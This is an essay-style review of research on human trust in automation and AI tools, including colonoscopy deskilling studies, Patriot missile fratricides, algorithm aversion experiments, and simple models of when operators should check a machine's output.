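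A follow-up in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least five millimetres across. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after giving it up, with three improving and three getting worse. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and fell to 36.3% without it, but the difference between the first and last figures nearly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

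Both studies can be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor could carry that habit into the next day's unassisted examinations and drop it a few months later. The experienced Norwegians may also have had no improvement to lose, since AI had not made them better at detection.

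There is also some evidence against even a temporary loss. Pedersen and colleagues report that Okumura and colleagues found no fall in unassisted detection over the three years after the software's introduction, though doctors may have improved enough in that time to hide a loss. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a study of only six doctors, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI, and never by hand, later scored better on measures of quality.

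The colonoscopy research offers uncertain support for the claim that skills decay and no support for the claim about overtrust. The drop in Poland happened with the software switched off, when there was no output to trust. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the software, so their result cannot show that better software would have caused a larger drop.

### Where trust has to outrun performance

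All five claims about the ability to check could be true without any increase in overtrust. If the hospital audits the new system every month and posts the error rate, the nurse can read that it gets 99.6% of doses right and believe exactly that. Her trust is then perfectly calibrated, even if she can no longer check the system at all. Operators who cannot check a machine may also be wary of it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

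The argument therefore also needs the premise that, as the machine improves, people's trust in it grows faster than its performance. Missed errors could have this effect if the operator counts them as successes. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong and c the share of those errors that the operator detects. She sees errors in a share ec of the outputs. If she judges the machine only by what she sees, she underestimates its error rate by e(1 − c), which is a measure of her overtrust. This gap grows only if the share of errors she misses, 1 − c, rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

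Here are some invented figures for three versions of the nurse's software:

| Version | Errors per 1,000 doses | Catch rate | Errors she sees | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Better | 4 | 25% | 1 | 3 |
| Best | 1 | 0% | 0 | 1 |

With the better version, her overtrust grows from 2 doses in 1,000 to 3. She also misses more errors, even though the software makes fewer than half as many as before. With the best version, she catches no errors and believes the software is perfect, but she overtrusts it less than she did the old version.

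If overtrust is the amount by which a user overestimates how often a machine is right, it can never exceed the machine's actual error rate, because nobody can think a machine is right more than 100% of the time. This limit holds however the user forms her beliefs. If a machine keeps getting better at a single task, overtrust in it must eventually shrink.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that trust spreads between tasks. A system that gets 99.9% of ordinary doses right may still get 30% wrong for children with a rare disease, and for those children the ceiling is 30%. If the nurse's trust follows the overall record, each improvement on ordinary doses makes her overtrust the system more when it doses these children. The hospital may also respond to a good record by giving the system harder work, such as diagnosis, where its error rate is high again.

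The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on advanced AI, says that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The persistence of this bias does not show that overtrust is growing. To support the argument, the bias would also have to increase with capability when the task, interface and accountability stayed the same.

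### The Patriot missile and the lessons of older machines

The Patriot air-defence system is a real case of trust spreading from one task to another. Hawley (2017) describes it in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the rules for this mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the radar picture is more cluttered and objects are much easier to mistake for one another.

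The army used Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and was delighted with it. Hawley says this led to complacency and then to unwarranted trust. Afterwards the army used less experienced crews and trained them less. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Even success against Scuds was no evidence that Patriot could tell a friendly jet from a missile, and experts disputed how many Scuds it had hit.

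The second of these accidents involved less trust than the first, but the commanders' greater wariness did not help them control the system. After the loss of the Tornado, they wanted to check again before anything fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. Patriot fired at once. The officer either did not know that it would or forgot under pressure.

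Hawley uses this history to answer people whose attitude he sums up as "We're better now, and that old stuff doesn't apply." He agrees that the technology has improved, but replies that many of the old lessons concern the work left to people, who still struggle to stay alert through hours when nothing happens and then take over in seconds. In 1992 he had written a paper applying the existing research on automation to air defence, and after the 2003 accidents one of the army's investigators told him that it had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account of his foresight, but it is a fair example of old findings still applying to a newer machine.

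Improvements in automation can make the problem worse or better. Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation, in which the machine still needs people to step in but leaves them badly placed to do so. A machine becomes more dangerous in this respect as it moves from manual control into the middle ground, then safer if it reaches full, reliable automation. He expected automated systems to stay in the middle ground for the foreseeable future. Bainbridge had concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. The army ignored this conclusion when it cut training after 1991.

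## The opposite prediction: learning systems will be distrusted

Some researchers expect the opposite problem, that people will be reluctant to use an advanced machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, even if it would do the job better than they can. The best-known argument for this concerns weapons, while the experimental support comes mostly from studies of people making forecasts.

### Knowing what a machine will do, and knowing why

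In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers currently have no way to develop the right kind of trust in an autonomous weapon. They distinguish trust based only on how predictable or reliable something is, which suits any equipment, from the trust people have in one another, which rests on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions.

Danks illustrates the difference in the Electrochemical Society's *Finding Trust and Understanding in Autonomous Technologies*, a reprinted article for general readers. He trusts his computer because he knows how it will behave, including when it will break down, but he trusts his wife because he understands her beliefs, values and personality. In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish "thin" trust in equipment, which requires knowing what the equipment will do, from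 "thick" trust in people, which requires knowing why they act as they do.

Soldiers need only thin trust in a truck, but they need thick trust in each other because they keep facing situations in battle that nobody trained for. If a soldier knows that her sergeant cares more about sparing civilians than about speed, she can guess what he will do in a village neither of them has seen.

Roff and Danks define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without operator intervention and adapts to changing circumstances. This makes it too unpredictable for thin trust. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks imagines ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing in advance how it would move through the room or whom it would count as hostile. Thick trust isn't possible either, because soldiers are unlikely to know why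 the weapon acts as it does, and human ideas of belief and desire may not apply to it. In the slides, Roff and Danks sum this up as "more autonomy ⇒ less trust", at least for weapons of the near future.

Konaev and colleagues cite these slides when discussing systems that learn and adapt, but the slides treat planning and learning as separate abilities and mention learning only in passing. Learning does make both problems worse. If a weapon changes after testing, its test record is less useful for predicting what it will do next, and anyone who had begun to understand its priorities may have to start again.

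They suggest three ways to build trust. An army could give each weapon a specialist handler, as it does with animals. It could train the weapon alongside the whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Or it could change how it develops and buys weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. The comparison with animals suggests that thick trust may not require much shared psychology. A dog handler can't ask a dog for its reasons, but she learns what distracts it and when it is likely to bolt. A soldier might get to know a machine in the same way, provided its behavior doesn't change faster than she can learn it.

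The argument is mainly about whether soldiers have good grounds to trust the weapon, and they may trust it without them. Roff herself, in Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* (2015), attributed the Patriot shootdowns to automation bias, saying that the screen warned operators the system would fire unless they acted, and they did nothing. (This fits the loss of the Tornado better than that of the F-18, which followed an officer's mistaken order.) Soldiers could just as easily place thin trust in a learning weapon that doesn't deserve it, particularly if it behaves consistently for months before doing something new.

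Danks has a better reason to expect caution from commanders. He told Increment that in modern Western militaries, whoever deploys an autonomous weapon will be responsible if it goes wrong, so militaries have a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. But once a commander decides to use one, the operator may still defer to it.

### People who watched a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on distrust, five studies with 2,367 participants in all. The paper uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting formula, and the statistical models in the studies did not learn during the experiment. The studies therefore test how people respond to a machine's mistakes, not Roff and Danks's claim about autonomy.

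In the first study, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real applicants' test scores, essays and other details to forecast how well each applicant had done compared with classmates. The researchers told them that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model to make the same forecasts.

The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result each time. Another made 15 forecasts themselves, the third group did both, and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned $1.

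In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them more. People who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them, across the five studies, saw it do better.

Confidence shows a similar pattern. On a five-point scale, people in the first study who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04, against 2.49 for those who had seen the model's forecasts. People's confidence in their own forecasts differed less, at 2.70 for those who had not seen their own mistakes and 2.47 for those who had, and this difference could easily be chance.

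The lower confidence in the model may have been quite accurate. The model's average payout was $1.78 out of a possible $10, so its forecasts were within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time. Participants' own forecasts were that close about 14% of the time. Someone who expected a sophisticated model to do well was right to lower her opinion of it, but wrong to choose an even worse forecaster. That choice was disuse of the model, even though her trust in it may have become better calibrated.

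A model that misses four times in five is also far less accurate than software that gets 99% of doses right. Dietvorst and colleagues tested a more accurate model in two studies where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. Its forecasts correlated at 0.92 with the true ranks, compared with 0.69 for people's forecasts, and people's average error was nearly twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model's forecasts still made people more likely to reject it, but the effect was apparently smaller. Converting the published test results into correlations between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model gives about 0.38 in the first study, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in the airline studies.

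This could be because better models put people off less, but the studies also differed in other ways. The airline participants took part online and chose a method for a single forecast, while those in the first study took part in a laboratory and chose a method for ten. In the first airline study, the effect was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model win, though it reappeared in a repeat with 1,036 people.

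In the last study, people could choose the model's forecasts or another participant's, but not their own. Watching the model forecast lowered confidence in it from 3.30 to 2.86, and watching the other participant lowered confidence in that person from 3.11 to 2.79. These drops are much closer in size than those in the first study. People may forgive machines less than they forgive themselves, but only slightly less than they forgive strangers.

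### People who had not seen any mistakes

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from other people. They gave participants identical advice and varied only whether they said it came from an algorithm or from people, so the preference can't be due to one source giving better advice.

In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, heard that the answer was 163 pounds, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

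weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A person who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice that is 20 pounds higher, and moves to 152 has covered 9 of the 20 pounds, a weight of 0.45. People gave the advice this much weight on average when they were told it came from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. They also preferred the algorithm's advice when predicting the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result for attractiveness, and the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

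The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without showing anyone the model's record, and 88% chose the model over another participant, while 66% chose it over themselves. They point out that participants in the earlier studies who had not yet seen the model perform also preferred it or were indifferent; people turned away from the model after watching it err.

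However, people can prefer an algorithm to a person without overtrusting it. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was nearly perfect, but people still moved less than halfway towards it. In another experiment, the algorithm averaged the guesses of 314 people. Logg and colleagues argue that participants should have adopted its answer outright, and by that standard the weight participants gave it, 0.34, was far too low.

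Experts were even more resistant. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 members of the public on tasks that included forecasting political events. The professionals heavily discounted all advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. The pilots in the false fire alert experiment behaved very differently, but they had trained with their aid and had an aircraft to fly, while the professionals only had to make forecasts and had their own opinions to defend.

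People's choices also depend on how they learn about a machine's performance. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that other researchers had presented as evidence that patients always prefer a human. They found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it did better. People may find a stated record easier to accept than a series of mistakes they have watched. But *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found that people were about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings, and that although many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, many others did not.

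### Flawless or broken

The perfect automation schema could explain both the high starting trust and the sudden loss of it. A schema is a set of expectations that people bring to a new case. People with this one expect a machine to be almost perfect, so they are surprised when it errs. *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* presents a questionnaire that divides the schema into high expectations and all-or-none thinking, the belief that a machine either works or doesn't.

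A simple calculation shows why the second part matters. Suppose the hospital nurse thinks there is a 90% chance that her new dose-checking software is flawless and a 10% chance that it is wrong 30% of the time. She therefore expects it to be wrong on 3% of doses. She expects the same error rate from a new colleague, but she knows that competent people make occasional mistakes.

After 20 correct answers, she is almost certain that the software is flawless, because broken software, which she expects to be wrong 30% of the time, would have had less than a 0.1% chance of getting all 20 right. If its true error rate is 1%, she now overtrusts it. Then she sees one mistake, which flawless software would not have made, so she concludes that the software is broken. She now distrusts it far more than she should, although a single mistake by her colleague would hardly change her opinion of him.

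The schema therefore predicts overtrust before the first visible error and distrust after it, so a study of new users and a study of users who have just seen a failure could reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

The evidence for the schema is mixed. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues report in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that more recent research contradicts the earlier findings. They investigated this by giving people a simulated medical X-ray task with help that supposedly came from an AI, an expert or a novice. Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe a rival pattern in a glossary entry, *Imperfect Automation Schema*. People trust AI less than human experts throughout, but trust in both falls after a failure and slowly recovers as correct recommendations accumulate.

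If that pattern is right, people don't start by expecting perfection from AI, and they don't judge its errors especially harshly. But visible errors still reduce trust. Trust also has longer to recover when the machine is more capable, because a machine that seldom fails will usually give many correct recommendations before its next failure.

### False alarms

False alarms are the machine errors people see most often. In the earlier example, the software gave 25 alerts for every 1,000 doses, 20 of them false, and the nurse soon began closing every alert unread.

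She is probably making a mistake, because the alerts are informative. An alert raises the chance that a dose is dangerous 40-fold, from 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) to 5 in 25 (20%). A one-in-five chance of preventing an overdose is well worth a minute's checking.

Closing alerts unread would also keep her from noticing if the hospital installed a version whose alerts were usually right. Distrust, too, can therefore sustain itself, which is a good reason to think that people can distrust a capable machine because of a worse one they used before.

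The hospital could reduce false alarms simply by telling the software to raise fewer alerts. Suppose it now flags only four of the five dangerous doses, along with two safe ones:

| Setting | Alerts per 1,000 doses | False alerts | Dangerous doses missed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25 | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Quiet | 6 | 2 | 1 | 99.7% |

The quiet setting is more accurate overall, and the nurse will probably much prefer it, but it lets one dangerous dose in every 1,000 through without an alert. She notices the machine's error when it gives a false alert, while a missed overdose looks to her like a safe dose. So the setting she trusts more may be the more dangerous one for patients.

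### Does lower trust mean less reliance?

In the forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that lower confidence in the model partly explained people's reluctance to use it. But people's choices shifted away from the model more than their stated confidence would suggest. Most of those who had watched the model forecast chose the human forecaster, even though they were, on average, about equally confident in both.

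People's ratings of an aid and their use of it can also point in opposite directions. In experiments on spotting objects in pictures, students rated automated aids more favourably than human ones but were more likely to underuse the automated ones. In the smoke-filled corridor, by contrast, people followed a robot they had just seen navigate badly.

The forecasting experiments also made it unusually easy to reject the machine, because doing so took no extra time and nobody was waiting for an answer. The wary nurse could not reject automation as easily on her busy ward.

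A survey could therefore find that more people use AI and fewer trust it without showing whether they overrely on it. Some users might check every answer and reject half, while others might distrust the tool but accept whatever it produces because they have a deadline. To tell these groups apart, researchers would also have to ask how often people check the output and what they do when they find a mistake.

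Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Some apparent distrust of a machine's accuracy may therefore be reluctance to give up all control over the decision.

### How often a better machine gives itself away

If people lose trust when they see errors, the effect of greater capability on trust depends on how many errors they see. As before, e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the operator detects. If errors occur independently, the chance that she sees none in n outputs is (1 − ec)ⁿ.

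Of the three invented versions of the nurse's software in the previous section, the old one gives a nurse about a 0.03% chance of seeing no errors in 1,000 doses. The chance is 37% with the better version, even though it makes an average of four errors in that time, and 100% with the best, whose errors nobody catches.

Operators could still distrust a machine that makes no errors. Roff and Danks are concerned with unpredictable behaviour, and correct behaviour can be surprising. If the software recommends an unusual dose for a good reason that the nurse doesn't know, she may count it as a mistake. Experts may do this often, since they have firm opinions to compare with the machine's output. A more capable machine could then lose trust when its output is based on something its operator doesn't know.

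The experiments provide much stronger evidence that people distrust machines after seeing them make errors than that people distrust machines simply for being capable or able to learn. If a machine's errors are rare and hard to spot, these findings suggest that its operators will have little reason to become wary until someone else finds a mistake and tells them.

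## The view that relying on a good machine is reasonable

An operator who sees no reason to be wary of a machine may be right. Checking takes time she could spend on something else, and the better the machine, the fewer errors she will find. On this view, people who watch a good machine less closely are mostly responding sensibly to its quality, and much of the evidence for complacency doesn't show that they did anything wrong.

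### How often an ideal operator would check

In 2000 the engineering psychologists Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the practice of inferring complacency from the failures that people missed, as researchers had done in experiments such as the 1993 flight simulation. They argued that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal operator would in her place, and that even an ideal operator misses some failures. In 2003 Moray contrasted complacency with scepticism (checking too often) and with "eutactic" behaviour, his word for checking at the best rate.

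They also objected that the word implies blame. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Researchers who study complacency do tend to define it by comparison with an ideal. For example, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, equates it with "sub-optimal monitoring".

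A simple model shows what the best rate depends on. Suppose the hospital nurse looks after an infusion pump whose flow sometimes drifts and stays wrong until she resets it. Let k be the cost of one look at the pump, λ the number of faults per hour, and h the harm done by each hour of unnoticed drift. If she looks every T hours, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average before she sees it, so the total cost per hour is

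k/T + λhT/2

which is smallest when T = √(2k/λh). With invented figures of k = 1 and h = 200, she should look every hour at a pump that goes wrong once in 100 hours, and every ten hours at one that goes wrong once in 10,000.

Over 10,000 hours, the old pump has 100 faults and delivers the wrong flow for about 50 hours. The better pump has one fault, which lasts about five hours. The nurse was checking the better pump at the best rate, and her patients received the wrong flow for about a tenth as long as before. Even so, an investigator who arrived after that one fault might well call her complacent for not looking at the pump all morning.

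She will also miss some faults altogether. If the old pump has occasional minor faults that correct themselves after 15 minutes, a nurse who looks once an hour misses three quarters of them. She may also fail to notice a fault when she does look. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety reference, points out that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out and how much evidence the person wants before acting, and that neither depends on how often the person looks.

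The 1993 participants who caught only 33% of a constant routine's failures may therefore have been complacent, or they may have been busy steering. To tell which, researchers would need to know how much an extra look at the gauges worsened the participants' performance on their other tasks. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to measure this. It describes the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where one of several tasks is automated, estimates the loss from people's actual behaviour, and applies the result to previously published data.

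People using constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, though they became more efficient over time. The paper concludes that this improvement is inconsistent with complacency. The trend is the reverse of what learned carelessness would produce, but people usually improve at an unfamiliar task, and that improvement could have hidden some growing carelessness.

The same model complicates the defence of these operators. Its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so a better machine would give people no reason to monitor it less. But in the pump model, the best monitoring rate falls as the pump improves. The best rate thus depends on how the modeller sets up the problem, which supports SKYbrary's remark that the optimal rate is very difficult to define.

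Competing tasks also cannot excuse every missed error. A review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias in people doing a single task, such as reading scans for cancer. In an experiment by Lyell and others, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulation. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with no decision support. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. They may have been saving effort, but that is harder to defend when no other task requires it.

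### Whether "complacency" explains anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) criticized the concept of complacency, using it as their main example of a "folk model", a popular notion that passes for a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. For example, an investigator who blames a pilot's missed warning on complacency may define complacency as overconfidence, self-satisfaction or a "low index of suspicion", all of which SKYbrary found in the literature. None of these definitions describes how a reliable machine leads to a missed warning.

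They also argued that nobody can prove a folk model wrong. If the only sign of the pilot's complacency is that he missed the warning, no evidence could show that he missed it for some other reason.

Their last complaint was that people apply these models to situations they were never meant for. The British railways may be an example. According to Aerossurance, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, which involved no automation, a team had walked back along the line with trains running and come to no harm, so they did it again after lunch. They agreed that they had been complacent, but the earlier safe walk explains their decision better than that label does.

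Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to what people do. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 conference paper is summarised by Aerossurance, preferred to ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. Her distinction is useful for automation because it separates two kinds of reliance. The wary nurse knew that the software missed dangerous doses and accepted the risk because she was busy, whereas a nurse who thinks the software is infallible perceives no risk. Publishing the software's error rate would help only the nurse who perceives no risk.

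In 2008, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that Dekker and his co-authors had criticised: trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They argued that many experiments support all three, and that situation awareness is distinct from related ideas such as attention and memory.

The reply only partly answers the 2004 criticism, because complacency is not one of the three concepts it defends. It is persuasive about trust, because experiments can contradict a claim that people overtrust a machine. Skitka's students followed many of their aid's wrong instructions, yet they underestimated how reliable it was. Experiments can also contradict claims about complacency. In the 1993 study, constant reliability made no difference when people had only one task. But Dekker and Hollnagel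 are right about crash investigations, because an investigator with a single crash has no such comparison to test the claim.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, traced their field's problems to the common view of people as components of work systems. A nurse who stops watching a pump to help a choking patient has not failed in the way a pump fails when it stops pumping. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to Dekker's similar criticism of situation awareness, agrees that the concept would be flawed if it only identified a faulty person, but proposes that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment. Complacency could also belong to the whole system, so that a hospital that stopped auditing its software would be complacent even if each of its nurses behaved sensibly.

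### How many errors get through

For patients, the number of errors that nobody catches matters more than the label. A better machine can reduce that number even if its operators become much worse at spotting its mistakes. The figures here are illustrative:

| | Old machine | Better machine | Better machine, used more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 10% | 1% | 1% |
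| Errors made | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Errors that get through | 30 | 8 | 80 |

The catch rate has collapsed from 70% to 20%, but among the first 1,000 cases only eight errors get through instead of 30. With error rate e and catch rate c, undetected errors per case are e(1 − c), the same quantity that measured the nurse's overtrust earlier. They therefore rise from machine 1 to machine 2 only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls:

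(1 − c₂)/(1 − c₁) > e₁/e₂

Here the miss rate grows from 30% to 80%, a factor of about 2.7, while the error rate falls by a factor of 10.

An operator's miss rate can't go above 100%, which limits the damage from checking less, so the argument for relaxing is strongest where people were poor checkers to begin with. An operator who used to catch 70% of errors missed 30%, so the miss rate can rise by a factor of 3.3 at most. If the old machine was wrong on 10% of cases, a new one that is wrong on fewer than 3% will let fewer errors through even if nobody checks it. But if operators used to catch 99% of errors, the new machine has to make less than a hundredth as many errors as the old one to give the same guarantee.

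A good machine also tends to get more work. When it handles 10,000 cases, 80 errors get through, compared with 30 when the old machine handled 1,000. Whether this is worse depends on who would otherwise have handled the extra 9,000 cases. The old machine and its operators would have let through another 270 errors, for a total of 300. Careful pharmacists who let through two errors per 1,000 cases would have added only 18, for a total of 48.

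### When a check is worth making

Suppose checking a machine's output takes one unit of effort and catches any error, preventing a loss of 50 units. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves 5 units on average and is well worth making. If it is wrong 1% of the time, each check saves 0.5 units on average, which is less than the effort it takes. The break-even point is an error rate of 2%.

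An operator who follows this rule checks all of the old machine's work and none of the better machine's. Over 1,000 cases, undetected errors rise from zero to ten, but the total cost falls from 1,000 units of checking to 500 units of losses. So a rise in undetected errors with a better machine doesn't prove that anyone relied on it too much.

The calculation assumes that the same person bears both the effort of checking and the loss from an error. In a hospital, the patient suffers the overdose that the nurse fails to catch. If she feels only a tenth of the loss, a check is worth 0.5 units to her even with the old machine, so she won't make it. Her choice may be reasonable given her own incentives, but it is still overreliance from the patient's point of view.

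Real checks also miss errors. If a check catches only 20% of errors, it saves an average of 1 unit with the old machine, which is barely enough to justify the check, and 0.1 with the better one. So the worse people are at checking, the less reason they have to check. A hospital that lets its nurses forget how to calculate doses could then truthfully say that their checks are a waste of time. Before accepting this, one should ask whether the hospital could have made the checks more effective or less burdensome.

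A nurse can also check some doses and not others. If one dose in ten is a child's, a system with a 1% error rate overall might be wrong on 0.5% of adults' doses and 5.5% of children's. Checking a dose then prevents an average loss of 2.75 units for a child and 0.25 for an adult. Checking only the children's doses reduces the total loss for 1,000 doses from 500 units to 325. To do this, the nurse has to know which doses the system is more likely to get wrong, which she can't learn from her experience with adults.

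A check can also reveal that the machine has changed. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 1% to 10%. A nurse who has sensibly stopped checking will not notice, but a random sample of 50 doses would contain about five errors, with about a 0.5% chance of containing none. If the hospital handles 1,000 doses a day and responds by checking them all, it saves 4,000 units a day, compared with the 50 units the sample takes.

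### Correlated, deliberate and catastrophic errors

These calculations assume that errors are independent, that nobody causes them on purpose, and that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each error. Each assumption can fail, and when one does, the advice to check a good machine less often needs to change.

Errors are correlated if they tend to occur together, for example because the software mishandles every patient with a certain condition. Suppose errors come in batches of 20, and finding one lets the hospital correct the rest in time. The error rate is still 1% on average, but one check per batch now costs 1 unit and saves 10, so a few well-placed checks are worth making. If nobody makes them, the harm may be greater than that of 20 separate overdoses, because a ward that can treat one poisoned patient may be unable to treat 20 at once. The operator's mistakes can also be correlated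 with the machine's. If both tend to fail on the same unusual patients, her overall skill is a poor guide to how many of the machine's errors she will catch.

Someone who wants to cause an error will look for the cases that nobody checks. If he can alter a prescription so that the software is certain to approve it, the error rate on those prescriptions is 100%, however accurate the software is on average. If people check only children's doses, he can alter adults' doses instead. Random checks are harder to evade. If he gains 10 units from each successful fraud and loses 90 when caught, randomly checking slightly more than one prescription in ten means he loses on average, provided that the checks are reliable.

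When an error could be catastrophic, a machine must be much more reliable before it makes sense to skip checking it. If an error costs 50,000 units instead of 50, a perfect check costing 1 unit is worth making unless the machine errs less than once in 50,000 cases. Being 95% confident of that would take about 150,000 consecutive cases without an error, and the machine would have to stay the same throughout. Few operators have such a record. Where one error could destroy the hospital, a low average cost is a weak reason to skip the check, because there may be no later cases to average over.

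### The duty to judge

Some philosophers think that deferring to a machine can be wrong even if the machine is reliable. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference may be rational when a system clearly outperforms people at something they can't verify, or can't verify in a reasonable time. They even allow that human intervention might then be undesirable. They object to what they call strong automation bias, in which an operator sees evidence against the machine's output and follows the output anyway. (In the weak form, she never consults the evidence, which they regard as closer to negligence.)

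In one of their examples, a radiologist's software classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient smoked heavily, both well-known warning signs. He concludes that it probably isn't benign, but discharges the patient because he considers the software the better authority.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the radiologist has failed in a duty. Institutions keep a person in high-stakes decisions so that somebody weighs the facts of the case and can justify the result to those it affects. If the radiologist can say only that the software is usually right, he has given a reason to trust the software but no reason to discharge this patient. They think an error made this way is more troubling than the same error by a machine openly given authority to decide. That seems plausible, since the hospital would have led the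 patient to believe that a doctor had judged the case.

They also argue that the radiologist is not acting autonomously, because his actions conflict with his beliefs about the nodule. They admit that this argument doesn't cover someone who is unsure of himself and consistently believes that the machine knows better. Their weaker argument for this case is that if he keeps deferring as evidence against the machine accumulates, he is no longer properly revising his beliefs.

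Arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software misjudges 1% of nodules and the radiologist misjudges 5%, independently of each other. When they disagree, the software is right 84% of the time, so if he must choose between the two answers, he should choose the software's. But its chance of being wrong has risen from 1% to 16%. If an error means a loss of 50 units and a perfect second check means a loss of 1, the check now prevents an expected loss of 8. Even someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore get a second opinion rather than rely on the software's general record.

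The duty to judge matters in its own right only when no further check is available. Jovchevski and colleagues let the operator follow the machine even then, provided she has reflected critically and takes ownership of the decision. In medicine, this requirement will seldom change what happens to the patient, who would presumably want the more accurate answer whatever its source. The duty has more force in war. They draw on the objection to autonomous weapons that a machine cannot appreciate the value of the life it takes. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to demand human judgement even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do. But an operator could fail in that duty while knowing the weapon's error rate exactly, so the argument gives no reason to think she overtrusts the weapon.

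The duty also assumes that people have time to judge. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used to produce lists of potential targets, and cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify the targets, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use of the system and cannot be attributed to automation bias. Moray and Inagaki had similarly argued against blaming operators for poor design.

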